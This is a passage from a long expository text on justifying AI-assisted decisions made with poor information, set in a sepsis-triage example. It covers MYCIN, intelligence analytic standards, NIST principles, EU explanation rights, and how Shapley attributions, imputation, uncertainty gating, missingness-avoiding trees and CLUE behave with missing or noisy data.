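The hospital could truthfully publish that figure, but it would badly mislead a doctor whose patient has a twelve-hour-old sample.

A reliabilist can answer that the hospital should measure accuracy separately for poor inputs, as uncertainty wrappers do. If the hospital has enough old samples with known outcomes, this separate accuracy figure is a strong reason to rely on the system. But someone has to notice that this patient's sample is old and match it to the right group, so the reason is specific to the case. The method also needs a lot of data. If a record can have any of ten defects, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and 10,000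 past patients would provide fewer than ten for each combination even if they were spread evenly. The hospital would also have no accuracy figure for a defect that nobody has listed.

An accurate prediction also doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Given the same prediction, and with the same aim of keeping the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable result is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting. Even on their view, someone has to weigh the harm of needless treatment against the harm of delay.

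#### Could a check or an appeal replace it?

A reason specific to the case can come from a new check instead of a written justification. If staff can repeat the blood test in ten minutes, the new result is a better reason than any explanation of the old one. Comparing the two sensors on the 737 MAX would have exposed the fault without any explanation of how MCAS worked. But a check is useful only if its result arrives in time and is independent of the original evidence. Reviewers can't tell whether it is independent if they don't know what the decision was based on. The people who reviewed the building in Minab may have had this problem.

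Appeals suit decisions that an institution can reverse, such as refusing a loan. They come too late after a missile strike, or for a patient who has died of untreated sepsis. People who appeal also need to know the reasons for the decision. Buijsman points out that someone may accept every fact in a file and still object to the reasoning, which they can do only if they know what it was. Henin and Le Métayer proposed in 2021 that people contesting a decision could suggest a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal and test it against the system's own. Buijsman doubts that this would work for an opaque model, because nobody knows exactly where its line is. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases helps people challenge the system as a whole, but does little to help them contest a mistake about one person.

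#### Does a justification supply a good reason?

A justification can be persuasive without being good. Véliz and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate the reliability of automated advice, and fluent reasons could make this worse. The objection that explanations come from opaque programs also applies to justifications.

Grounding partly addresses both worries. A doctor can open the laboratory record, read the time on the sample and redo the arithmetic without trusting the program that wrote the justification. Nobody can do this for the calculation inside a neural network, so developers have to test whether the system reports that step faithfully. If they cannot show that it does, the hospital has to rely on the step's measured accuracy and tell its staff that it is doing so. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors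 justify decisions made with a system's help. That seems right as long as the doctors know the explanations are approximate.

Justifications also let people combine their own knowledge with the system's. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system whose recommendation is the best one possible on its own information. The person deciding knows a further fact that, combined with the system's information, would show the recommendation to be terrible. If the system gives only its conclusion, the person cannot make the connection, and it seems wrong to hold them responsible for the bad decision. In the triage example, a nurse might know that the laboratory has just withdrawn a faulty batch of test kits. The nurse would have a reason to mention this if the system's output were "treat, because of a positive blood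 test" rather than just "treat".

A written justification is most needed when poor information could cause serious harm that nobody can prevent with a check or undo on appeal. The argument does not show that every automated decision needs one. For a spam filter working on ordinary email, its track record can be enough. The argument also does not rule out opaque models. Buijsman proposes that people must be able to explain the final decision, and that an opaque system can help them do so if it supports their thinking instead of giving them a ready-made decision to approve.

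### Where people have asked for such justifications

#### MYCIN

In the 1970s, doctors could ask the computer program MYCIN to explain its advice on antibiotics for serious infections. The program, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University, used several hundred if-then rules. One rule applied if the patient had a primary bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism had probably entered through the gut. It gave "suggestive evidence" of strength 0.7 that the organism was *Bacteroides*. This "certainty factor" was on a scale from −1 to 1 and was not a probability. Doctors could answer "unknown" to MYCIN's questions or attach a certainty factor to their own answers, so the program could take some account of doubtful input.

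When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. These answers were faithful because they showed the rules the program had actually used.

But MYCIN's answers gave only part of the justification for its advice, because they left out the medical reasons for the rules. In a 1983 paper, William Clancey, who worked on the project, discussed a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. A doctor treating a child for a life-threatening infection would need to know it to decide whether to break the rule.

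#### The US intelligence standard

US intelligence agencies require something similar of human analysts. Their directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, followed the mistaken pre-war assessments of Iraq's weapons. It dates from 2007, and the Director of National Intelligence reissued it in 2015. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions, explain what makes a judgement uncertain, and consider alternatives. Where appropriate, they must also identify signs that would change the judgement.

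In the directive, "unlikely" means a probability of 20% to 45%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. An analyst would call sepsis "unlikely" in the triage patient at 28.5%, although the range of 17% to 40% extends into "very unlikely". The directive prohibits analysts from putting a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers could confuse how likely an event is with how good the evidence about it is. Of the two hospitals that report 28.5%, only the one that had checked thousands of old samples could report high confidence.

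#### NIST's principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out four principles for AI systems in its 2021 report NISTIR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Under the first three, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand them, and they should correctly reflect how it produced those outputs. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is the most relevant to poor information because it requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

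NIST illustrates this with a program that identifies birds. A picture of an apple is outside its purpose, and a picture of a bird may be too blurred for it to name the species. In both cases the program should give a warning instead of a species, ideally with the reason. The blurred picture is like the rejected eye photographs in Thailand. As the Thai trial shows, the principle covers when a system should hold back but not the consequences of a refusal, so a system could follow all four principles and still choose a harmful action.

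#### The European right to explanation

EU law gives people affected by automated decisions some rights to an explanation. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the credit assessment. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court handling the case, which decides how much the customer may see.

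That ruling interprets a provision of data-protection law on automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also covers decisions that people make using the output of a high-risk system. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for emergency patient triage.

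Whether people can already use this right is less clear. The amended Article 113, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions, so the right formally applies already. But lawmakers have postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so people may find the right hard to enforce before then.

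An organisation with a duty to explain may also lack the necessary evidence. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds it applied. If the supplier later updates the model, the company may be unable to reconstruct the decision. To explain a decision faithfully, a hospital therefore has to store these details when it makes the decision.

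Neither EU rule explicitly requires an organisation to state how weak its evidence was or how it weighed the possible errors. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that affected people need to know the goals and values behind a system as well as how it works. They sketch two information sheets for a planned Austrian system that would have rated jobseekers' chances of finding work. One gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people, and the other lists the employment agency's ethical principles. Listing principles does not show that anyone followed them. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets them in practice, which would ground the justification.

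### The six requirements

Each of these sources requires only part of what a doctor, reviewer or patient would need. The following list draws on their requirements and on the argument for requiring justification, but it is not an established standard.

1. The evidence and its source. The justification identifies each piece of evidence that the decision depends on and where it came from, so that another person can look it up. Without this, nobody can check whether a claim is grounded or whether a second opinion is independent.
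2. The quality of the evidence and its gaps. A record earned on good inputs is a weak reason when the present inputs are poor, so readers need to know what is old, doubtful or contradictory, and what is missing that they would normally expect to have. ICD 203 demands this most directly.
3. The step from evidence to conclusion, reported faithfully. The account must describe what actually produced the conclusion, as MYCIN's HOW answers did, and must not be an argument composed afterwards. If nobody can establish how the system took the step, the justification has to admit this and give the system's measured accuracy on similar inputs instead.
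4. The remaining uncertainty. If the evidence supports only a range, the justification gives the range. It also distinguishes a figure based on measurement from one based on a guess.
5. Why this action, given the costs of error. A probability alone does not determine what to do, as the case of the premature babies shows. The justification states how bad each mistake would be and why the alternatives are worse.
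6. What would change the decision. This tells staff what to check next, and it gives people affected by the decision something specific to contest. The EU court's suggestion about different personal data and the warning signs in ICD 203 both serve this purpose.

In the triage example, with no fresh test and no senior doctor available in time, the system's recommendation to treat would have this justification:

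| Requirement | Content in the triage example |
|---|---|
| Evidence and source | A positive blood test in the laboratory record; hospital figures showing that one in ten similar patients has sepsis, and that a fresh test is positive in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without |
| Quality and gaps | The sample is twelve hours old, there is no newer one, and the hospital has not studied how quickly results go out of date |
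| Step to the conclusion | A fresh positive result would mean a 47% chance of sepsis; allowing an even chance that the old result is no longer informative lowers this to 28.5% |
| Remaining uncertainty | The chance of sepsis could be anywhere from 17% to 40%, because the even chance is the staff's estimate |
| Why this action | Missed sepsis is three times as harmful as needless treatment, so the expected loss is 0.71 for treating and 0.86 for waiting |
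| What would change it | A negative fresh test, a senior doctor becoming free, or evidence that fewer than about 40% of results this old are still informative |

The 40% in the last row comes from setting the probability of sepsis equal to the treatment threshold of 25%. If *q* is the chance that the old result is still informative, then

*q* × 47% + (1 − *q*) × 10% = 25%

which gives *q* ≈ 0.4. The staff's own estimate of *q* runs from 20% to 80%, so an honest justification has to admit that waiting might be better. It can add that treating still has the lower worst-case expected loss. Waiting would also be better at 28.5% if missed sepsis were less than about 2.5 times as harmful as needless treatment.

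A busy doctor will not read a table like this for every patient. The system could instead display a short message and keep the details for anyone who wants to check them:

> We recommend treating now for possible sepsis. The main evidence is a positive blood test from twelve hours ago (laboratory record attached), and we do not know how reliable results of that age are. The chance of sepsis is about 28%, but could be anywhere from 17% to 40%. Treatment is still the safer choice because missing sepsis would be about three times as harmful as treating unnecessarily, and no new test or senior doctor is available in time. A negative new test would reverse this advice.

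Parts of the justification can come from outside the model. An ordinary database can supply the time and source of the sample, and the hospital provides the weights for the two errors. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should automate this kind of moral reasoning, but staff can agree on the weights in advance and publish them, so that the program only has to insert them into the justification.

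A list like this could also expose some bad decisions before anyone acts on them. If the strike in Minab had required an officer to first enter a recent date on which someone had confirmed the database entry, the officer would have needed a new picture before going ahead.

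## How common explanation methods behave on missing and noisy data

The triage system can show its whole calculation because the arithmetic takes only a few lines. A neural network may perform millions of operations for each patient, so developers usually run a second program to estimate what mattered to the output. Most of these programs produce a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. When some inputs are missing or noisy, both kinds of explanation can mislead even if the program that produces them works as intended.

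### How Shapley values divide the credit

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a model, the players are the inputs, or features, and the winnings are the prediction. For a model with *p* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

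The sum covers every set *S* of features other than *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only those features. The second bracket is the change in the output from adding feature *i* to *S*. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output from adding feature *i*, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

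Suppose a model gives a patient a risk score of 10 with no information, 20 if the only input is a fever, 30 if the only input is low blood pressure, and 60 with both. Fever adds 10 to the score if it is included first and 30 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. Low blood pressure adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The two values sum to 50, the whole rise from 10 to 60.

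*v*(*S*) is hard to calculate because most trained models need a value for every input. Developers could train a separate model for every set of features, but 20 features have more than a million sets, so the usual programs simulate removal instead. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes several ways to do this, such as replacing the feature with zero or its average, averaging the model's output over many plausible values, or having a second model generate a realistic substitute. These methods can give different Shapley values for the same model and patient.

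The theory behind SHAP, the most popular method for estimating Shapley values, includes a "missingness" property, which requires that a missing feature get no credit (*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, 2025). This property covers only the features that SHAP itself has marked as removed, so it does not protect against incomplete records. If a hospital's software has already filled a gap in the record, SHAP treats the filled-in number as present.

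Counterfactual explanations identify changes that would alter a model's decision, instead of dividing credit for it among the inputs. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, describe them as the smallest such changes, as when a bank tells an applicant that 10% more income would have secured the loan. To keep the suggestion realistic, they use the most similar training case that belongs to a different class.

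### Credit for a measurement nobody made

Doctors who suspect sepsis often measure lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Suppose a linear risk score adds 0.4 for each unit of lactate, and the population mean is 2.0. If the attribution treats features as independent, the Shapley value of lactate is simply

0.4 × (lactate − 2.0)

Nobody measured this patient's lactate, so the software has to fill the gap.

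| How the software fills the gap | Value used | Attribution | What a reader is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 2.0 | 0 | Lactate did not matter |
| Prediction from the patient's other readings | 3.5 | 0.6 | High lactate raised the risk |

Both conclusions are wrong. Lactate would also get an attribution of 0 if the laboratory had measured it at exactly 2.0, but a normal result is reassuring and an absent one is not. The 0.6 belongs to the readings the software used to predict 3.5, perhaps a fast heart rate. Developers can fix this by treating the imputation and the model as one system and attributing its output to what is in the record. Heart rate then gets the credit for its effect on the lactate estimate, and lactate gets 0 unless the system also uses the absence of the test as a clue. Developers still need to label that 0 to show that nobody did the test.

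Counterfactuals have a similar problem. Suppose the patient's other readings put the score 0.7 above average, and the system raises an alarm at 1.0 above average. If the system fills in the mean for lactate, the score stays at 0.7 and no alarm sounds, but if it fills in the predicted value, the score rises to 1.3 and the alarm sounds. A counterfactual program could then report that the alarm would not have sounded if lactate had been below 2.75, and a doctor might think the laboratory had found a higher level. This figure becomes useful if the system adds that nobody has measured lactate and that a result below 2.75 would cancel the alarm, because staff then know which test to do.

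*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measures "phantom attribution", the credit an explanation gives to an absent measurement. Kamalov took the complete records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, hid every combination of four expensive kinds of test, and had a model predict who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Across five ways of handling the gaps, the hidden tests received 12% to 23% of all the credit, and 28% to 45% when all four were hidden. The share was lowest when the model received an extra input marking each gap, but no method brought it to zero. The share also depended on the reference point for the attribution, so the percentages are not fixed properties of each method.

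Kamalov also had language models turn the attributions into written reports. Reports were more likely to cite a hidden test as evidence when the attributions had given the hidden tests more credit. Measuring accuracy may not reveal this problem, because a filled-in value can improve predictions by adding information about the population without adding any about the individual patient.

### How filling gaps changes what looks important

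In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) randomly deleted 20% to 80% of the values in four complete datasets and filled the gaps with six different methods. They then compared the resulting Shapley values with those from a model trained on the complete data. In a dataset of Californian house prices, latitude was the most important feature when the data were complete, but local income ranked first when 20% of the values were missing, whichever method filled the gaps.

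The best predictions did not always come with the best explanations. These are the mean squared errors for three of the methods when 40% of the house-price data were missing:

| Method of filling gaps | Error in predictions | Error in Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the feature | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| missForest, which predicts missing values with decision trees | 0.239 | 0.093 |
| DIMV, which estimates them from a bell-curve model of the data | 0.268 | 0.067 |

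DIMV distorted the explanations least. Filling in missing values with the mean produced almost twice as much error in the Shapley values as DIMV but slightly better predictions, so a developer choosing by prediction error would reject DIMV.

Some models, such as XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, accept data with gaps directly, but XGBoost's explanations differed most from the originals. For house prices this comparison is unfair because the original explanations came from a linear model, so the change of model may account for part of the difference. The tests on handwritten digits, which used an XGBoost classifier, are more informative. With 80% of the pixels missing, the error in Shapley values was 0.142 when XGBoost processed the incomplete data directly, compared with 0.041 to 0.053 after imputation.

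Vo and colleagues also show mathematically that filling gaps with the mean in a simple linear model gives each filled-in value an attribution of zero, as in the lactate example. These zeros lower a feature's average attribution (ignoring sign) across a whole hospital. If lactate averages 0.5 among patients who were tested, but doctors test only 40% of patients, its average over all patients is 0.2. A manager might conclude that the test contributes little and could be dropped, even though the figure is low mainly because doctors seldom order it. Gaps in the training data can have the opposite effect. Filling them with the mean reduces a feature's variation, which can make the model give it a larger weight.

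The deleted values in these experiments were missing completely at random, which is rare in hospital records. A variable can also be missing from an entire site, for example when one hospital never measures lactate. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) found that filling such gaps before calculating Shapley values produced up to 3.1 times the squared error of methods without imputation. The paper proposes leaving the gaps unfilled, using the incomplete sites only to reduce random error in the estimates, and excluding sites whose data are incompatible. In simulations, the error from this approach was between a third and a half of the error from imputation.

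### Explanations that look too certain

Single imputation fills each gap once, and later calculations treat the estimate as a measurement. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values and repeats the calculation for each. If the plausible lactate values for the patient are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, the attributions are −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Their average is still 0.6, but the spread shows that a real measurement might have lowered the score instead of raising it.

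Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested how the method of filling gaps affects confidence intervals for measures of a feature's average importance, including one based on Shapley values. They generated 1,000 artificial cases, removed 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, filled the gaps, and retrained models on resampled data to calculate a 95% interval for each measure. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting and counted how often the interval contained the figure from complete data, which should happen about 95% of the time. Intervals based on single imputation often missed that figure, especially when gaps were filled with the mean. In most settings, only multiple imputation came close to 95%.

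Another test removed 40% of the values from data on 1,599 red wines. The squared error in predicting a wine's quality was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with the mean filled in. Mean imputation made alcohol content, the most important feature, look far less important than it was. It also gave narrower intervals than the complete data did, which made the explanation look more certain despite the missing values.

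Multiple imputation did well partly because it overestimated the variation while the resampling method underestimated it, and the two errors cancelled. Golchian and Wright warn that this may not happen elsewhere. Their intervals describe a feature's importance across many cases, so they do not show that a range such as −0.2 to 1.4 for one patient's lactate would be accurate.

### When removing a feature confuses the model

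Attribution programs can give misleading explanations even when the record is complete, because they deliberately remove features. Sridhar and colleagues describe a model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the picture, the model answered "healthy", although the tumour was still visible, because pictures with black patches were unlike its training data. An attribution program would count the blacked-out parts as evidence of a tumour because removing them changed the answer.

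This is missingness bias, a systematic distortion in a model's predictions when someone removes features. The researchers measure it by comparing how often the model gives each answer on complete inputs, *pₖ*, with how often it does so after features have been removed at random, *qₖ*:

bias = Σ *qₖ* log(*qₖ*/*pₖ*)

If the model predicts "tumour" for half of the complete scans but only a tenth of the altered ones, the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the frequencies stay the same, the bias is zero.

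Their correction, MCal, adjusts the model's raw scores *z* to *Wz* + *b* without changing the model itself. Developers choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected answers for altered inputs match the model's answers for the complete ones as closely as possible. When there are two possible answers, *W* and *b* contain only six numbers in total, and standard training is guaranteed to find the best correction of this form. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesigning the model did. XGBoost's built-in handling of gaps made the bias worse on two of the tables, which fits the distorted explanations that Vo and colleagues found. On the brain scans, MCal also made SHAP better at identifying features that were enough on their own to preserve the model's prediction.

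MCal calls for caution because it rewards the model for keeping its original answer even when the removed features were the evidence for that answer and the model should become less certain. Matching overall frequencies also doesn't guarantee that the right patients get each answer. The explanations describe the corrected model, so a hospital that adopts MCal must also use that model for its decisions. This seems feasible, since the correction did not reduce accuracy in the tests.

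### Noise and unfamiliar cases

Explanations can change even when predictions don't. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish two kinds of leukaemia using 72 samples with 7,129 gene measurements each. They split the samples into training and test sets in three ways. All three models classified their test samples perfectly, but SHAP gave a different list of the top three genes each time. A laboratory that followed up only one list could spend its budget on genes that looked important by chance.

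Their remedy is to resample the data, retrain the model and recalculate the attributions many times. They then score each feature as

RoSHAP = (1 − *P*₀) × *m*² / *s*

where *P*₀ is the share of runs in which the feature got no credit, *m* is its median credit in the other runs, and *s* is the standard deviation of its credit. A feature scores well if it gets a lot of credit in nearly every run. In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried real information, this method put eight of the ten among its top twelve. Ten runs were enough to achieve that. A single SHAP run put no more than five there and gave zero credit to the most informative feature of all.

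RoSHAP is mainly useful for finding which features matter in general. Each run trains a new model, so the combined score does not describe the model a hospital actually uses, which is the one a patient's doctor needs to know about.

Noise can distort SHAP explanations more in cases where the model is uncertain. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) added columns of random numbers to datasets, up to ten for every real feature, and retrained the models. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between versions of a model. SHAP gave the random columns a substantially larger share of the credit in the most uncertain cases than in the least uncertain ones.

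In another test, replacing the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values changed the prediction much less in uncertain cases than in confident ones, which suggests that SHAP had not found the features the model was using. However, uncertain predictions may also have had less room to change, since such replacements usually move a confident prediction further.

Aleatoric uncertainty is less closely related to instability. Zhu and colleagues measured how much SHAP attributions changed when they slightly altered the inputs in ten datasets. Across three methods of estimating aleatoric uncertainty, its correlation with instability ranged from −0.31 to 0.68 and was mostly weakly or moderately positive. Leaving out the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty often strengthened the correlation. With one method, it rose from −0.31 to 0.52 for a wine dataset, but with another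 it fell from 0.56 to 0.17 for an iris dataset. High aleatoric uncertainty is therefore a reason to check an explanation's stability, but estimating the uncertainty can't replace that check.

### Withholding explanations when uncertainty is high

If explanations tend to be worse in uncertain cases, a system can use uncertainty to decide whether to show one, which is called uncertainty gating. Zhu and colleagues propose that when epistemic uncertainty is high, the system should withhold the usual explanation and report that the model lacks relevant training. They propose giving a counterfactual if only aleatoric uncertainty is high, and a feature attribution if both kinds are low.

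Their evidence for the first rule is mainly single examples, such as a glass sample far from anything in the training data, for which the attribution made little sense. For the second, they show that cases with high aleatoric uncertainty usually have a counterfactual close by, because similar cases fall into different classes. But a very close counterfactual may differ from the original case by less than the measurement error. If a blood-pressure cuff is noisy, telling staff that a reading 3 points lower would have changed the decision mostly shows that they should measure again.

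Mikriukov and colleagues tested gating on a larger scale. They added ten levels of noise to 500 test cases from each of three datasets and called an explanation stable if its feature ranking scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for agreement with the ranking for the clean input. They then discarded the half of the explanations with the highest epistemic uncertainty. The first column of figures below follows from their reported results.

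| Dataset | Stable before gating | Stable among those kept | Share of stable explanations discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% | 43% |

Gating worked very well on the bean and rice data, though it discarded many good explanations. It helped much less on the wine data, where people had scored quality subjectively and uncertainty was less useful for separating good explanations from bad ones. With a neural network and LIME, a method that approximates a model near one case with a simple linear formula, gating slightly lowered average stability on the wine data, from 0.747 to 0.725. Developers therefore need to test gating and set its threshold on their own data. Gating will also miss any mistake that all versions of the model share.

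A more serious drawback is that withholding only the explanation leaves people with a recommendation but no reasons when poor information makes reasons most necessary. The system in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) avoids this by withholding the prediction as well. It learns to score explanations from examples labelled for quality, and gives no output if the score is below a threshold. But this is a form of abstention, and it causes the same problems as rejecting eye photographs in Thailand. In the triage example, staff would get no advice on the crowded night when nobody else could take the case.

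#### Unstable explanations of unstable models

Gating can also withhold accurate explanations, because it treats instability as a fault in the explanation when the model itself may be unstable. Suppose a model relies on lactate for patients with a temperature above 39°C and on blood pressure for everyone else. If a thermometer shows 38.9°C and then 39.1°C, the main reason for the prediction changes from blood pressure to lactate, and both explanations are correct. Smoothing out the difference or hiding the explanation would conceal that a tiny error in temperature changes which measurement the model relies on.

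Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate instability in the explanation method from instability in the model. Common tests slightly alter a picture and check whether the explanation changes. In one of their examples, slight random noise caused the model to misclassify about half of the altered copies, so a test using such copies would partly measure the model's weakness. They instead generated pictures that looked similar to the original and received nearly the same score from the model, and attributed any differences in the explanations to the explanation method. Their test ranked the methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained models, while the order often changed under earlier tests.

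The same study suggests that stability alone is not a good reason to choose a method. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of a picture, was the second most stable method but the least faithful to what the model relied on. The new test also has a weakness, because a model can give two inputs the same score for different reasons. If this happened with the two readings in the thermometer example, which it could, the test would wrongly count an accurate change in the explanation as a fault. The study tested only images.

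When an explanation is unstable, it is therefore better to report this than to hide it. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest showing the uncertainty next to the explanation. If nobody can tell how the model reached its answer, the six requirements call for its measured accuracy on similar cases instead. The system can still list the evidence and the gaps, since these come from the patient's record and do not depend on the attribution. For the patient with no lactate result, the entry could read:

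> Lactate was not measured, so the system used an estimate of 3.5. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 5.5. A measured value below 2.75 would cancel the alarm.

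## Explanation methods that show the evidence and its limits

A feature attribution can assign importance to a lactate level that nobody measured, because the attribution program runs only after the model has used the filled-in value. Developers can address this earlier by training a model that rarely needs missing values, or by building a system that records each piece of evidence, its strength and what counts against it.

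### Models that avoid missing values

*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues, 2025) compares two decision trees for diagnosing cognitive impairment. The ordinary tree begins with an MRI scan that shows the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. But 77% of the patients had no scan, so the tree relied on filled-in values for them. The other tree never needed a missing value. It begins with a short test of mental ability and uses the scan only for patients who scored badly, all of whom had one. Its area under the curve was 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

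The training method looks for the model with the lowest total of

prediction error + *α* × *ρ*

where *ρ*, the "missingness reliance", is the share of cases in which the model needs at least one missing value. Developers choose *α*, which sets how much accuracy they will give up to reduce that share.

A tree-building algorithm normally picks, at each point, the question that best separates the outcomes. The new version adds a penalty that grows with the number of patients at that point who lack the value. Suppose the scan question would leave an error score of 0.20 and the mental test 0.25, 77% of patients lack a scan, and the penalty is 0.1 times the share of patients without the value. The scan's total is then 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.277, so the algorithm uses the mental test first. All the patients who score badly on that test have a scan, so the penalty for them is zero and the algorithm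 can use the scan next.

A linear formula cannot adapt in this way because it uses the same inputs for every patient. For these models, the more often an input is missing, the more heavily the method penalises its weight. This tends to remove often-missing inputs from the formula.

These are some of the results on test data. The arrows lead from the ordinary model to the one that avoids missing values. Random forests and boosted trees both combine many decision trees.

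| Prediction and type of model | Area under the curve | Cases relying on a missing value |
|---|---|---|
| Change in dementia diagnosis, single tree | 0.727 → 0.741 | 11.7% → 0.1% |
| Change in dementia diagnosis, random forest | 0.750 → 0.780 | 66.1% → 3.2% |
| High blood pressure, boosted trees | 0.848 → 0.832 | 95.7% → 0.3% |
| Life expectancy above the median, single tree | 0.922 → 0.897 | 18.3% → 12.3% |
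| Credit risk, linear model | 0.791 → 0.758 | 75.4% → 5.7% |

Reliance on missing values fell greatly in most cases, and accuracy changed little. But the researchers had accepted a small loss in advance by choosing the model with the lowest reliance among those with at least 95% of the best area under the curve. The loss was clearest for the linear model of credit risk.

A single tree of this kind serves as its own explanation because a doctor can follow the patient's path through it and find mostly real measurements on it. Forests and boosted trees lose this advantage, since nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once.

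The method depends on values being missing in a pattern. If a laboratory loses 20% of its results purely by chance, a model that uses the result for every patient will rely on a missing value in at least 20% of cases, whatever its structure. The pattern can also change. If the hospital stops scanning patients who score badly on the mental test, the second tree will need scans that were not done. Stempfle and colleagues suggest that a tree could then stop at the question that needs the missing scan and give the prediction for all patients who reach that point. They also note that when a value's absence helps predict the outcome, a model that receives a marker for the missing value may predict better than one that avoids relying on that value.

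The method helps less with the patient in the triage example, because a twelve-hour-old blood test is not missing and so the penalty does not apply. Developers could count old results as missing, but a tree that avoided them would not use their evidence at all.

### Explaining the uncertainty instead of the prediction

A tree that avoids lactate also does not show whether measuring it would help. Other methods try to identify which inputs make the model uncertain, so that staff can check them.

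Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, search for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model confident. Changing the input directly works badly, because scattered changes that look like noise can make a model confident for no good reason. Their method, CLUE, therefore uses a second model that compresses each input into a short code and can reconstruct a realistic input from a code. It works as follows:

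1. The second model compresses the uncertain input into a code.
2. It reconstructs an input from the code. CLUE calculates the first model's uncertainty about this input, *H*, and its distance from the original, *d*.
3. CLUE adjusts the code to reduce *H* + *d*, and repeats the previous step until the total stops falling.
4. It highlights the differences between the original input and the final one.

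Suppose a triage model is uncertain about a patient with a high fever, low blood pressure and a normal lactate level of 1.0. CLUE might return a similar patient with a lactate level of 3.5, about whom the model is confident. This directs the doctor to the lactate reading, but it does not mean that the true level is 3.5. The reading of 1.0 may be a laboratory error, or it may be correct and the patient unusual.

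Antorán and colleagues tested whether such pairs help people understand a model. They showed machine-learning students one case about which the model was uncertain and one about which it was confident, then asked whether the model would be confident about a third. Students were right 82% of the time when CLUE made the pairs. They were right 62% of the time when other people chose the pairs or the confident case was picked at random, and 53% of the time with a simpler method based on the model's sensitivity to each input. Each version had only ten participants, who predicted the model's behaviour rather than making decisions about patients.

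CLUE's main weakness is that its second model, if too simple, drops details when it reconstructs an input. CLUE then highlights those details even though they are unrelated to the uncertainty. A single suggested change may also miss other causes of the uncertainty. *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set of changes instead, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that summarises these changes for people auditing a model.

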